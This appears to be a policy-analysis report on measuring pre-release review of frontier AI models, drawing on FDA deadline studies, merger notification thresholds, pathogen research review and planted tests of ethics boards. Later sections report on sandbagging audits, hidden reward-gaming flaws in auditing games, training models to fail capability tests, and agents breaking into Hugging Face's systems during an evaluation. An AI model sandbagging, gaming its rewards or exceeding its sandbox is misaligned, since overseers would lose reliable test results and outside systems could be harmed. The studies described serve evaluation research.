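Carpenter and Grimmer's model leaves out queues and assumes the product stays the same during review, and they list both as limitations. For AI, the second matters more, because developers fix their models during review, so an extra week can make a model safer as well as better understood.

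### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by a deadline. If it misses too many deadlines, it risks losing tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested how deadlines affect the timing of approvals, using 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. Priority drugs, which treat a condition that no existing drug treats well or improve on existing drugs, had a six-month deadline. Their chance of approval was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before the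 FDA had deadlines, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight.

For other drugs, the peak came in month 12 under a 12-month deadline. After the deadline moved to 10 months in 1997, the peak moved to month 10, although the drop after month 10 was not statistically clear. The difficulty of the drugs is unlikely to explain a peak that moves with the deadline. However, the sample contains only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it doesn't show how long a typical applicant waited.

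Whether the hurried approvals were less safe is more controversial. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* comparing drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found that 14% of the near-deadline drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black box" warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, compared with 3% of the others.

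The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records were also missing some, and he released the raw data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, which lowered the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to three.

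About 13 of the 88 drugs had problems, compared with the 4 expected at the other group's rate, so the finding rests on roughly nine extra drugs. A simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But with counts this small, a disagreement over four or five warnings matters.

In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison with 337 drugs and more statistical controls. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 32. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected the errors and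 added the variables, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, was defending his own agency, but Carpenter had already conceded some errors.

Confounding is a serious worry because difficult drugs take longer to review, and more of them may still be waiting as the deadline approaches. One check is to compare drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that took just as long to review before the FDA had deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues report that such a comparison supported their finding.

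They also suggest that haste might do harm by leaving too little time to work out a drug's warnings. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of rushing to finish drug labels at the end of a review, when they should have been settling the warnings. If rushed labeling caused the harm, the agency may have been correct to approve the drugs but given them the wrong instructions.

Approvals can bunch even without an official deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) that drug approvals surged in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly. The drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including deaths. How hard a drug is to review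 has no obvious connection with whether it is approved in December, so difficulty is less likely to confound this comparison, unless companies time their weaker applications for the end of the year.

It seems clear that deadlines bunch decisions. Some evidence also suggests that bunched decisions are less safe. The FDA data on this are disputed, but the work on December approvals makes the evidence somewhat more convincing.

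### Thirty days instead of ninety

The draft of Executive Order 14409 would have given the US government up to 90 days with a covered frontier model. President Trump planned to sign it on May 21 but rejected it after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI czar, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The signed order allows 30, which looks more like the result of bargaining than an estimate of how long the tests take.

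How much the cut matters depends on how quickly testers find things. Suppose they need 60 days on average to find a particular serious flaw, and are equally likely to find it on any day of testing. The chance that they miss it in t days is e^(−t/60), so they would miss it 22% of the time in 90 days, 61% in 30 and 79% in 14. A team twice the size might get 60 days' work done in 30, which would lower the 30-day figure to 37%. If the average were 10 days instead of 60, the original team would miss the flaw only 5% of the time in 30 days. The UK institute allowed several weeks for its most thorough testing, so 30 days isn't obviously inadequate. The law firm Haug Partners suggests, in *AI Regulation in Development* (2026), that 30 days may be both too long for a competitive market and too short for adequate testing.

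If reviews repeatedly ended on day 30, the window would probably be affecting when they end, but that would not necessarily mean testers had run out of time. Developers may have scheduled their releases for day 31, so nobody would gain by finishing on day 20. Officials may also want to keep the model for the full period to use it to secure government systems. Signs of haste would be planned tests that were never run, requests for more time, and more flaws found after release in the models that testers finished latest.

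A few reviews would be enough to detect bunching. If reviews ended on random days, at least three out of four would end in the last three days only about 0.4% of the time. Measuring the effect on safety is much harder. Researchers would need about 140 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the drug study's, which was 15% versus 5%. The United States is unlikely to review that many covered models for years.

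### If the reviewer has not answered by day 30

De Mooy objects that nobody outside the scheme knows when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it expires. The executive order does not settle these points, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found the framework still unpublished in mid-October. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that hears nothing may legally release its model on day 31, but after what happened to Anthropic, it might prefer to wait for a clear yes.

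A review body might receive 20 models and finish examining 12 of them within 30 days, objecting to 2 and clearing 10. What happens to the other 8 depends on the rule for models the body has not decided on by then.

| | Silence means release | Silence means refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 18 | 10 |
| Released without a finished examination | 8 | 0 |
| Held back | 2 | 10 |
| Formal rejections | 2 | 2 |

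The rejection rate is 10% whether silence means release or refusal. When silence means release, a shortage of testers lets unexamined models onto the market. Worried testers have to object before the deadline, so objections would tend to bunch up just before it. When silence means refusal, the same shortage leads to long waits. Under this rule, officials can also stop a model by doing nothing, without ever writing down a reason.

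De Mooy wants a time limit on review, after which the model is released unless the government invokes a specific legal authority and explains its reasons. That would make refusals visible, but more models would be released unexamined if the reviewing body were short of staff. The body could weaken the rule by asking developers to withdraw and resubmit, which restarts the clock. Anyone measuring time in review would then have to treat the two submissions as one review.

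### Whether delay costs more than it protects

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues against mandatory approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. Developers often produce a new model within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Castro expects mandatory approval to discourage experimentation at American companies while foreign developers continue their work. He also expects determined attackers to use open models from abroad. He thinks insecure software is the deeper problem, and he supports voluntary testing by CAISI.

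The aircraft comparison has little bearing on a voluntary window of 30 days. If a review delays every model by 30 days and development continues meanwhile, models come out as often as before and users are always 30 days behind. That is a real loss, particularly for companies that rely on frontier models, but a smaller one than a permanent slowdown. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) warn these companies about delayed access to new capabilities.

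However, development might not continue as before. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) points out that the framework's limits on employees' access could keep a company's own staff from using the model during the 30 days. If they would have used it to build the next model, each review could delay later models too. Staff without access may also struggle to reproduce and fix a flaw, which would push the repair past the end of the window. But a dangerous model can also do harm inside the company, so limiting its use there may be part of the benefit.

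Researchers could test Castro's claim about speed if developers gave the reviewer their planned release dates in confidence before testing started. They could compare those dates with the actual ones, though developers would have some incentive to name optimistic dates. They could also check whether the time between a company's releases grew after June 2026. To test his claim about safety, researchers would need a record of serious flaws that only the official testers found and that developers fixed before release. To test the claim about foreign substitutes, they would need to measure how soon an open or foreign model matches the one under review. If it takes two weeks, a 30-day delay gives defenders at most two weeks' advantage over attackers.

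Cato objects mainly to unpredictability. It argues that nobody knows what made Anthropic's and OpenAI's models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough, and that the government now runs a "licensing system in disguise". Cato dislikes FDA-style approval too, but thinks it at least requires technical grounds and offers some due process. Faster testing would not resolve this complaint, because the delays Cato objects to come after testing or are unrelated to it. Published reasons and dates would help test Cato's account. It would gain support if companies with similar test results waited for very different lengths of time after testing ended, and the longest waits fell on companies in dispute with the administration. With so few companies, however, one unusual case could easily produce that pattern by chance.

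Supporters of the window reply that the delay itself can protect people. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, which represents software and AI developers. She welcomed a phased approach that puts strengthening critical infrastructure and fixing vulnerabilities first. Her support is notable because much of the burden of delay falls on her members, although she was praising a voluntary scheme.

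Whether a delay works depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If defenders fix 20 a day, they will fix 600 in 30 days and all of them in 50, so the last 40 days of a 90-day window would add no protection. If they fix 2 a day, they will fix only 60 in 30 days, and 820 would still be open after 90. The executive order published in the Federal Register directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Organisations like these may be slow to install a patch even when one exists.

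The order's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities could collect most of the data needed to test this. It could record when defenders found each flaw with a model's help, when a patch became available, and what share of affected systems had installed the patch by the release date. Researchers could see whether attackers exploited the unpatched systems after release. They would also need to estimate how many of the same flaws defenders would have found without early access, perhaps by giving a second team only the older, public models.

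## Rule changes and surveys: which cases stay away from review

Counts and waiting times describe only the cases that reach a reviewer, but a change in who must submit can reveal something about the cases that never do. If a government exempts some cases and keeps reviewing the rest, researchers can check whether the exempted activity becomes more common. If it does, the review was probably deterring people, even if reviewers had rarely rejected anything.

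### The merger threshold of 2001

The best-known study of this kind concerns American mergers. Until 1976, firms could complete a merger before the government knew about it, and undoing one was slow. After El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore made firms notify the federal antitrust agencies of larger deals and wait 10 to 30 days before completing them.

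Small deals were exempt from notification. The original limit was $10 million measured by the smaller firm's assets, or $15 million measured by price, and Congress raised it to $50 million in 2001. Mergers below the limit were still illegal if they harmed competition, and the agencies could challenge any they heard about.

Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) used the change to study what notification had been preventing. It covered more than 57,000 mergers between 1994 and 2011, some large enough to need notification throughout and others that needed it only before 2001. After the change, total notifications fell abruptly by 70%, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero.

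So far this shows only that the agencies stopped looking. To see whether firms behaved differently, Wollmann separated mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm customers, from all other mergers. His estimate has the form

effect = (C₁ − O₁) − (C₂ − O₂).

C₁ is the change after 2001 in the yearly number of small, newly exempt mergers between competitors, and O₁ is the change for other small, newly exempt mergers. C₂ and O₂ are the same changes for large mergers, which still needed notification. The estimated effect is (C₁ − O₁) − (C₂ − O₂). Suppose small mergers between competitors rise by 300 a year and other small mergers by 50, while large mergers of both kinds rise by 20 each. The estimate is then (300 − 50) − (20 − 20), or 250 a year. A general increase in small mergers would raise C₁ and O₁ together and cancel out. An increase in both small and large mergers between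 competitors would raise C₁ and C₂, and would largely cancel out too.

The actual estimate in Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) was 324 extra mergers between competitors a year. That is a large effect compared with the average of about 570 mergers of this type and size a year (10,302 over the whole 18 years). The chart in the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) shows newly exempt mergers between competitors rising relative to other newly exempt mergers after 2001. No such gap appeared among deals that still needed notification.

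The estimate could reflect something else that happened to small competitors in 2001, when the dot-com boom was ending. Software accounted for about a tenth of the exempt mergers between competitors, but leaving it out barely changed Wollmann's estimate. The estimate also barely changed when he dropped every deal above $150 million, which meant comparing small deals with medium-sized ones instead of giant ones.

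The agencies blocked an average of 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, a fall of about 30%. Because notifications fell by 70%, the number of blocked mergers per notification roughly doubled. Anyone following that rate would have thought merger control was getting tougher, even though hundreds of extra mergers a year were going through with almost no chance of an investigation.

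#### Were the extra mergers harmful?

In *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) accepts that the threshold changed how many mergers took place but objects to the word "stealth" as sinister. Firms may have avoided small mergers before 2001 because notification was expensive, or because they feared that the agencies would wrongly object to a harmless deal. Wollmann also counted two firms as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and such codes are often far broader than a real market. Stapp cites a study of 80 American cartel indictments, in 52 of which the industry was at least 100 times the size of the affected market.

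This objection is fair against using the 324 as a count of harmful mergers, but weaker against the finding that firms responded. If many of the supposed competitors did not compete, the two groups of mergers should have behaved more alike, making the gap harder to find. Ordinary paperwork costs apply to both groups, but fear that regulators will mistakenly object affects mainly mergers between competitors, so some of the extra mergers may well have been good ones that review used to discourage.

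Wollmann later found direct evidence of harm in the American kidney dialysis industry. Microeconomic Insights' summary of his work, *How to Get Away with Merger*, reports that exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and the quality of care fell. Requiring notification of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have cost $10 million and brought roughly $2 billion in benefits. The result may not carry over to industries with national markets, because dialysis markets are local and a small purchase can remove a patient's only alternative.

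*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* studies the same change with a different method, comparing industries that were more and less exposed to it over two decades. The reform was associated with a shift towards deals within the same industry and towards companies that buy repeatedly, though the pattern differed sharply between manufacturing and services. These results broadly support Wollmann's findings on what firms did, but don't settle whether there was harm.

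#### Deals that nobody announces or that fall just under the line

The original study probably missed a lot of avoidance because it left out deals with undisclosed prices. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* returns to these deals, which made up about 60% of a larger sample. Lawyers warn clients that publicity can alert the agencies to deals they would otherwise miss. After 2001, the number of deals with undisclosed prices grew nearly 50% relative to those with disclosed prices, and mergers between competitors also rose among the undisclosed group.

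He could work out some of the hidden prices. American accounting rules make listed companies report what they spend on acquisitions each year, so if a company spent $40 million in a year when it made one acquisition, that acquisition cost $40 million. Most of the prices he recovered were between about $10 million and $100 million, so most of these deals would have needed notification under the old rules. He concluded that earlier estimates had missed more than half of the business activity involved. The exemption had therefore reduced what both outsiders and the agencies could see.

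Firms can also shape a deal to fit an exemption. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the notification threshold. The contract terms of these deals tended to leave more room to negotiate and assign a low price. Afterwards, product prices and profit margins rose at the buyers and their competitors, which makes an innocent explanation less likely.

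Wollmann had decided against a test of this kind for the 2001 change because the law forbids firms to manipulate a deal's value to avoid notification, and because people like round numbers. His data contained 293 deals at exactly $50 million and fewer than 100 in each of the narrow bands on either side. Since 2005 the threshold has moved up or down each year with the size of the economy, and in 2022 it was $101 million. It is now seldom a round number, so clustering should be easier to recognise.

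### Asking the people who dropped the deal

Exemptions rarely change, so some competition authorities have used surveys instead. In 2007 the accountancy firm Deloitte surveyed 202 UK companies and 234 competition lawyers in London and Brussels, The Lawyer reported. The survey was for the Office of Fair Trading, then one of Britain's competition authorities. For each merger that the authorities blocked or modified, firms abandoned or altered about five others, according to a summary by VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy.

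The VoxEU article treats five as a lower bound, because the survey caught only mergers on which a firm had taken outside legal advice, and some companies must have dropped plans without it. But other biases push the figure up. When a client abandons a merger after warnings about competition law, price and debt, the competition lawyer may remember the competition warning best. Lawyers also like to believe that clients follow their advice. And the Office of Fair Trading had reasons to want a large number, since government auditors had criticised its efficiency two years earlier. It could now point to savings of about £600 million a year against a budget of £70 million.

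The answers also don't show whether the abandoned mergers would have hurt anyone. *Wider benefits of competition policy and enforcement*, a review by the CMA, the current British authority, still concludes from the wider literature that deterrence is a multiple of the direct effect, though it concedes that precise estimates are difficult. The Deloitte survey can probably support no stronger claim than "several times".

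The ratio of deterred to blocked mergers is a poor tool for estimating deterrence elsewhere. The Centre for Competition Policy (2017) points out that a perfect merger regime would deter every harmful merger and so block none, which would make the ratio infinite. The ratio also rises when a reviewer becomes lax. If an authority that blocks 20 mergers a year and deters 100 starts blocking only 5, and still deters 100 because lawyers haven't noticed yet, the ratio rises from 5 to 20. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have no veto, so multiplying their formal rejections by five would always give zero.

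Researchers could still ask AI developers what they changed because they expected officials to object. There are so few frontier developers that nobody's answers would be anonymous, and each company would want to seem careful without seeming to have built something dangerous. Questions about particular decisions would work better than general ones. An interviewer could ask a team which safeguards it added in the month before it gave a model to the testers, then separately ask someone on the product side who had wanted to launch sooner the same question.

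### Pathogen research that rarely reached the reviewers

In the United States, a review of dangerous biological research had almost no cases because the agencies funding the research decided which proposals to send it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up the review in 2017 to cover "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful and that could probably spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. Funding agencies had to refer any proposal that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use one. A departmental group then weighed the risks and benefits and made a nonbinding recommendation, but it could not call in a proposal that a funder had not referred.

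By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. All three came from one institute within the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH had first funded two of the projects in 2013, and the government had paused them in 2014, so the group saw at most one new project in about five years.

Funders may have had few projects to refer. The definition left out natural pathogens, disease surveillance and vaccine development, and the other health agencies said they rarely fund work of this type. Researchers may also have redesigned their projects to stay outside the definition. NIH staff let them choose between going through the departmental review and changing or removing the part of the work that would trigger it. The review has worked as a deterrent if a redesign makes the experiment safer,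 but researchers have only avoided it if they change just the description.

The remaining possibility is that funders did not refer projects they should have. GAO found that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told the auditors that it could mean either more likely than not or certain. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, although their own institute had written extra guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. GAO did not identify any project that a funder had wrongly failed to refer. It concluded that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every project it should. That is a serious fault in a review, but it doesn't establish that dangerous work got through.

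The three referrals to HHS were few compared with two other counts of related research, which suggests that much depended on the funders' judgement. When the government paused some research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, NIH identified 21 projects that the pause covered. Between late 2017 and mid-2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the most closely watched pathogens and toxins. Neither figure is the number of referrals HHS should have received, because the 2014 pause used a different definition and most of the later work probably didn't enhance anything.

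GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) brings the total to four referrals by July 2025. Three of those projects were acceptable only after researchers modified them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding. These results make the review look unusually strict, but they would be the same whether funders had referred every relevant project or only one in ten.

HHS had still not acted on the 2023 recommendations by December 2025, but NIH had suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" that June under an order from President Trump. A new policy issued in July 2026 bans federal funding for such research, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Institutions must now check all their life-sciences projects, including those nobody had thought risky, and an independent body reviews the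 possible cases. An institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of funding.

虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026, in Chinese) reports that 40 projects the US government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. The new definition is much broader than the old one, so this does not show that the old system missed 36 of them. About half of the 40 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of risky experiments, thinks the new policy could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

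Reviewers could still use the change to answer the question GAO left open. If they went back to the projects that both definitions cover and found many that funders had not referred to the old group, that would be direct evidence of missed referrals, unlike a rise in total cases.

### How an AI model can stay outside review

American AI review depends even more on the people it might inconvenience. A scientist's funder is at least part of the government, but under Executive Order 14409, the AI developer itself chooses whether to ask if its model qualifies.

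Other schemes try to settle this with a threshold for the computation used in training. The EU's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). An earlier US federal rule and a bill now before Congress set the threshold at 10²⁶. Developers know how many operations a model will need before training starts, and a large training run requires expensive hardware that is hard to hide. But De Mooy lists several ways a model can stay below the threshold. Developers can structure their training to keep the total under it. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If a model needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations this year and methods become three times as efficient, an equally capable model will need about 0.7 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the European rule, even if nobody is trying to avoid it. Additional training after the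 main run can also make a model much more capable while adding little to the total.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be exempt from review in the United States, since the framework reportedly covers only closed models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its August preview, which is consistent with an exemption but doesn't confirm one. More than 25 organisations have asked the White House to publish the framework. If the exemption exists, it removes review for the models whose problems are hardest to correct after release, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. A company might also publish a model's weights to avoid review, but this seems unlikely to happen often, since the company would be giving away a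 product that was expensive to train.

A company may also use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should examine internal use, because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. For example, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations. The American scheme is tied to release, so a model that stays inside the company may never be reviewed. Reviewing releases could even make internal use more attractive, and that shift would appear in the record only as fewer releases.

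Finally, a developer can decline to take part. De Mooy thinks companies have joined mainly because refusing looked worse for them than agreeing, and suggests that the government could let them advertise that a model has completed review. That would make refusals more visible and might lead customers to ask about them. But a small company might refuse because it can't wait 30 days, and a careful large one because it distrusts government computer security. A refusal would therefore be only modest evidence that a model is dangerous.

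### The American request to test first

Sometimes a government changes which models reach a reviewer without changing any law. In September 2026, for example, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked to test new models before the British did, according to Politico. The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that this was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British institute.

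The request affects measurements of British review in the same way as a new exemption. Suppose the institute normally examines ten models a year before release and finds serious flaws in four. If it now receives three of those four only after release, its pre-release rate of serious flaws drops from 40% to 14%, or one model in seven. Models would seem much safer, or the testers less thorough, though neither had changed. The missing models are also likely to be the most capable, because American officials most want to see those first.

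Researchers could also use the episode to study the value of a second review. Any serious flaw the institute found when it later tested these models was one that the earlier American testing had not removed. If it found many, that would suggest the second reviewer adds a lot.

However, there is no clear date on which to base a clean before-and-after comparison. A senior American official told Politico that the policy for every new frontier model had been to test it in the United States first. Yet the safety document for OpenAI's Astra, released on September 3, includes results from the British institute. American testers may have finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it too, or the policy may be newer than the official implied. By October the institute was testing the latest models, so the request may have changed the timing of British tests more than their number.

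### Tests for avoidance, and why AI has too few cases

A researcher could look for AI models clustered just below a computing threshold, as Kepler and colleagues did with mergers. The researcher would plot the number of models at each level of training compute, fit a smooth curve to those well away from the threshold, and count how many more models fall just below the threshold than the curve predicts.

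Suppose the curve predicts 5 models in that band and avoidance adds 40%, making 7. Without avoidance, chance would still produce 7 or more about 24% of the time. Researchers would need a band where they expected about 45 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a 40% excess. Most developers also don't publish exact computing figures, and if outside estimates are wrong by a factor of two, models just below the line get mixed up with models just above it.

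Clustering would also mean something different under the American scheme, where the threshold concerns what a model can do. A developer who trims a training run to 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations may have a model as dangerous as one at 1.1 × 10²⁵. A developer who removes some of a model's hacking ability to stay below a capability threshold has made the model safer, which counts as deterrence. But the developer could get the same scores by training the model to do badly on the tests. Only officials who know a classified threshold could look for clustering around it.

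Wollmann's design is hard to copy because there are so few frontier models. The natural version would compare closed models with open-weight ones, before and after the American framework took effect in August 2026, to see whether the gap in their rates of serious flaws changed. Suppose each of the four groups has six models, and half of them have a serious flaw. The 95% margin of error on the estimated effect is then about 80 percentage points. Even if no closed model released after August had a serious flaw, the result could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 20 points would take nearly 100 models in each group. Wollmann had more than 3,000 mergers a year.

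Open-weight models are also an imperfect comparison group. Their developers read the same news about Anthropic's shutdown in June and might become more careful even though no one would review their models. The comparison would then understate the effect of government action. The shutdown came between the signing of the executive order and the completion of the framework, so a change in the autumn could be a response to any of these three events.

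Researchers can get a little more information from each model by measuring how long a jailbreak takes to find instead of whether one exists, or by testing several versions from the months before release, though versions of the same model are not independent cases. Testing a random sample of unreviewed models would at least show how dangerous they are, without inferring it from how developers behave around a threshold.

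### Restraint that may have nothing to do with review

Some behaviour that looks like deterrence may have another cause. Anthropic restricted Mythos to roughly 50 companies in April 2026, nearly two months before President Trump signed the executive order. If it had done so in July, people would probably have credited the new scheme with the restriction.

Anthropic was already under some official scrutiny in April, because it had a testing agreement with the government. But the testers could not stop a release, and the model's hacking ability gave the company reason enough for caution. It could foresee damage to its reputation, and presumably to other people's computers, if criminals got hold of the model. Estimates of H₀, the harm expected without review, should account for this kind of restraint. A study that attributes every limited release after June to the order will overstate the order's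 effect.

The reason for a restriction can also change over time. After the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, government pressure may have been part of the reason those companies didn't have it.

The company's latest pause is harder to interpret. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic attributes the pause to its own judgement about its safeguards. But the government had forced two of its models offline in June after someone reported a jailbreak, and a company that feared a repeat would also want better filters.

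How the pause ends will be one clue to its cause. The voluntary explanation becomes more convincing if Anthropic resumes releases when the filters meet a standard it set for itself, before officials have tested them, and deterrence becomes more convincing if it waits for government approval. Comparing Anthropic with its competitors will be of limited help. OpenAI and Google face the same reviewers, so if they keep releasing models, fear of review seems a weaker explanation for Anthropic's pause. But the government hasn't shut down a model from either of them, and Anthropic may reasonably expect harsher treatment.

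## Planted tests and repeated reviews: measuring what a reviewer catches

A rule change can show that some cases never reach a reviewer, but not how well the reviewer examines those that do. To measure that directly, a researcher can submit a case with a known fault and see whether the reviewer notices it. Because the researcher chooses the case, developers' choices about what to submit can't distort the result. This planted test therefore estimates the detection rate, which can't be determined from the number of approvals or the days spent in review.

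### A fictitious device and three ethics boards

In 2008 and 2009, GAO investigators ran an undercover test of American research ethics boards, which must approve trials of experimental drugs and devices on people before they begin. Kutz (2009) described the test to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The investigators invented a company, a researcher and an implant to help women heal after surgery. They wrote a vague study plan using material from the internet, forged the researcher's CV and medical licence, and made the device match FDA examples of significant-risk devices. They sent the plan to three private boards by email and fax.

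One board asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board had accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, which a search of the FDA's online database would have exposed. The other two boards asked for so much more, including the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan, that the investigators gave up. A member of one of these boards later said the proposal was the riskiest he had seen there.

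Two of the three boards therefore caught the danger. But none of the three questioned the forged CV or licence, so the score was zero out of three if the planted fault was the fraud. Anyone running a planted test has to decide beforehand what counts as finding the fault.

The investigators had picked boards whose paperwork looked less burdensome, so these three were probably laxer than most. They are also a tiny sample of the roughly 2,300 boards that a later GAO review counted in the United States. The investigators sent no sound study for comparison, so a board that rejected everything would have gotten a perfect score.

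ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the approving board as Coast IRB, which admitted its mistake and promised reforms. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported that Coast announced in April 2009 that it would close. Other boards began to wonder whether their own checks were good enough. If they tightened those checks, the test's result was soon out of date.

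The two careful boards would not have protected patients, because one approval was enough to start the trial. If every board independently catches two-thirds of such studies, an applicant who tries three boards has a 70% chance of at least one approval. The investigators also set up a fake board, advertised "Fast Approval!", and received a study involving invasive surgery from a real company.

### Two committees for the same paper

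When nobody can plant a convincing fault, an organiser can still send the same case to two sets of reviewers. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, did this in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. The conference chose 10% of submissions at random and gave each paper to two committees, which did not know about the experiment. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

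The 23% figure depends on how papers are counted. The 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews count as agreements, and leaving them out raises the figure to 27%. Counting certain borderline decisions as agreements lowers it to 16%.

Two reviewers can agree without being accurate. If both approve everything, they always agree and never catch anything. Their disagreements are more informative because they set a minimum error rate. If every case has a right answer, one of the two is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. A 23% disagreement rate would imply an average error rate of at least 11.5%. The actual rate could be much higher, because this calculation misses cases where both make the same mistake.

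There may be no right answer about how good a conference paper is, since reviewers differ in taste as well as in care. Whether an attack gets past an AI model's safeguards is closer to a matter of fact. If two teams with the same access test the same model and only one finds a working attack, the other missed it.

### Looking for a flaw that someone put there

AI researchers call their planted tests "auditing games". One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In an early exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), the model secretly aimed to game the system that scored it in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered this.

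Unlike people, who know the answer after playing once, AI auditors can start the same game afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent, so those figures may overstate its ability. Another Anthropic agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, although a person then had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

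#### When the auditors also face harmless models

The UK's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations ran a harder exercise on "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Three or four auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the opposing team had given them odd habits to make them look suspicious. The auditors did not know which models were sandbagging or how any of them had been trained. They had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try new prompts and inspect the models' internal activity.

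The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging, so they classified only one of the five correctly. An auditor who trusted every model would have classified three correctly. In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

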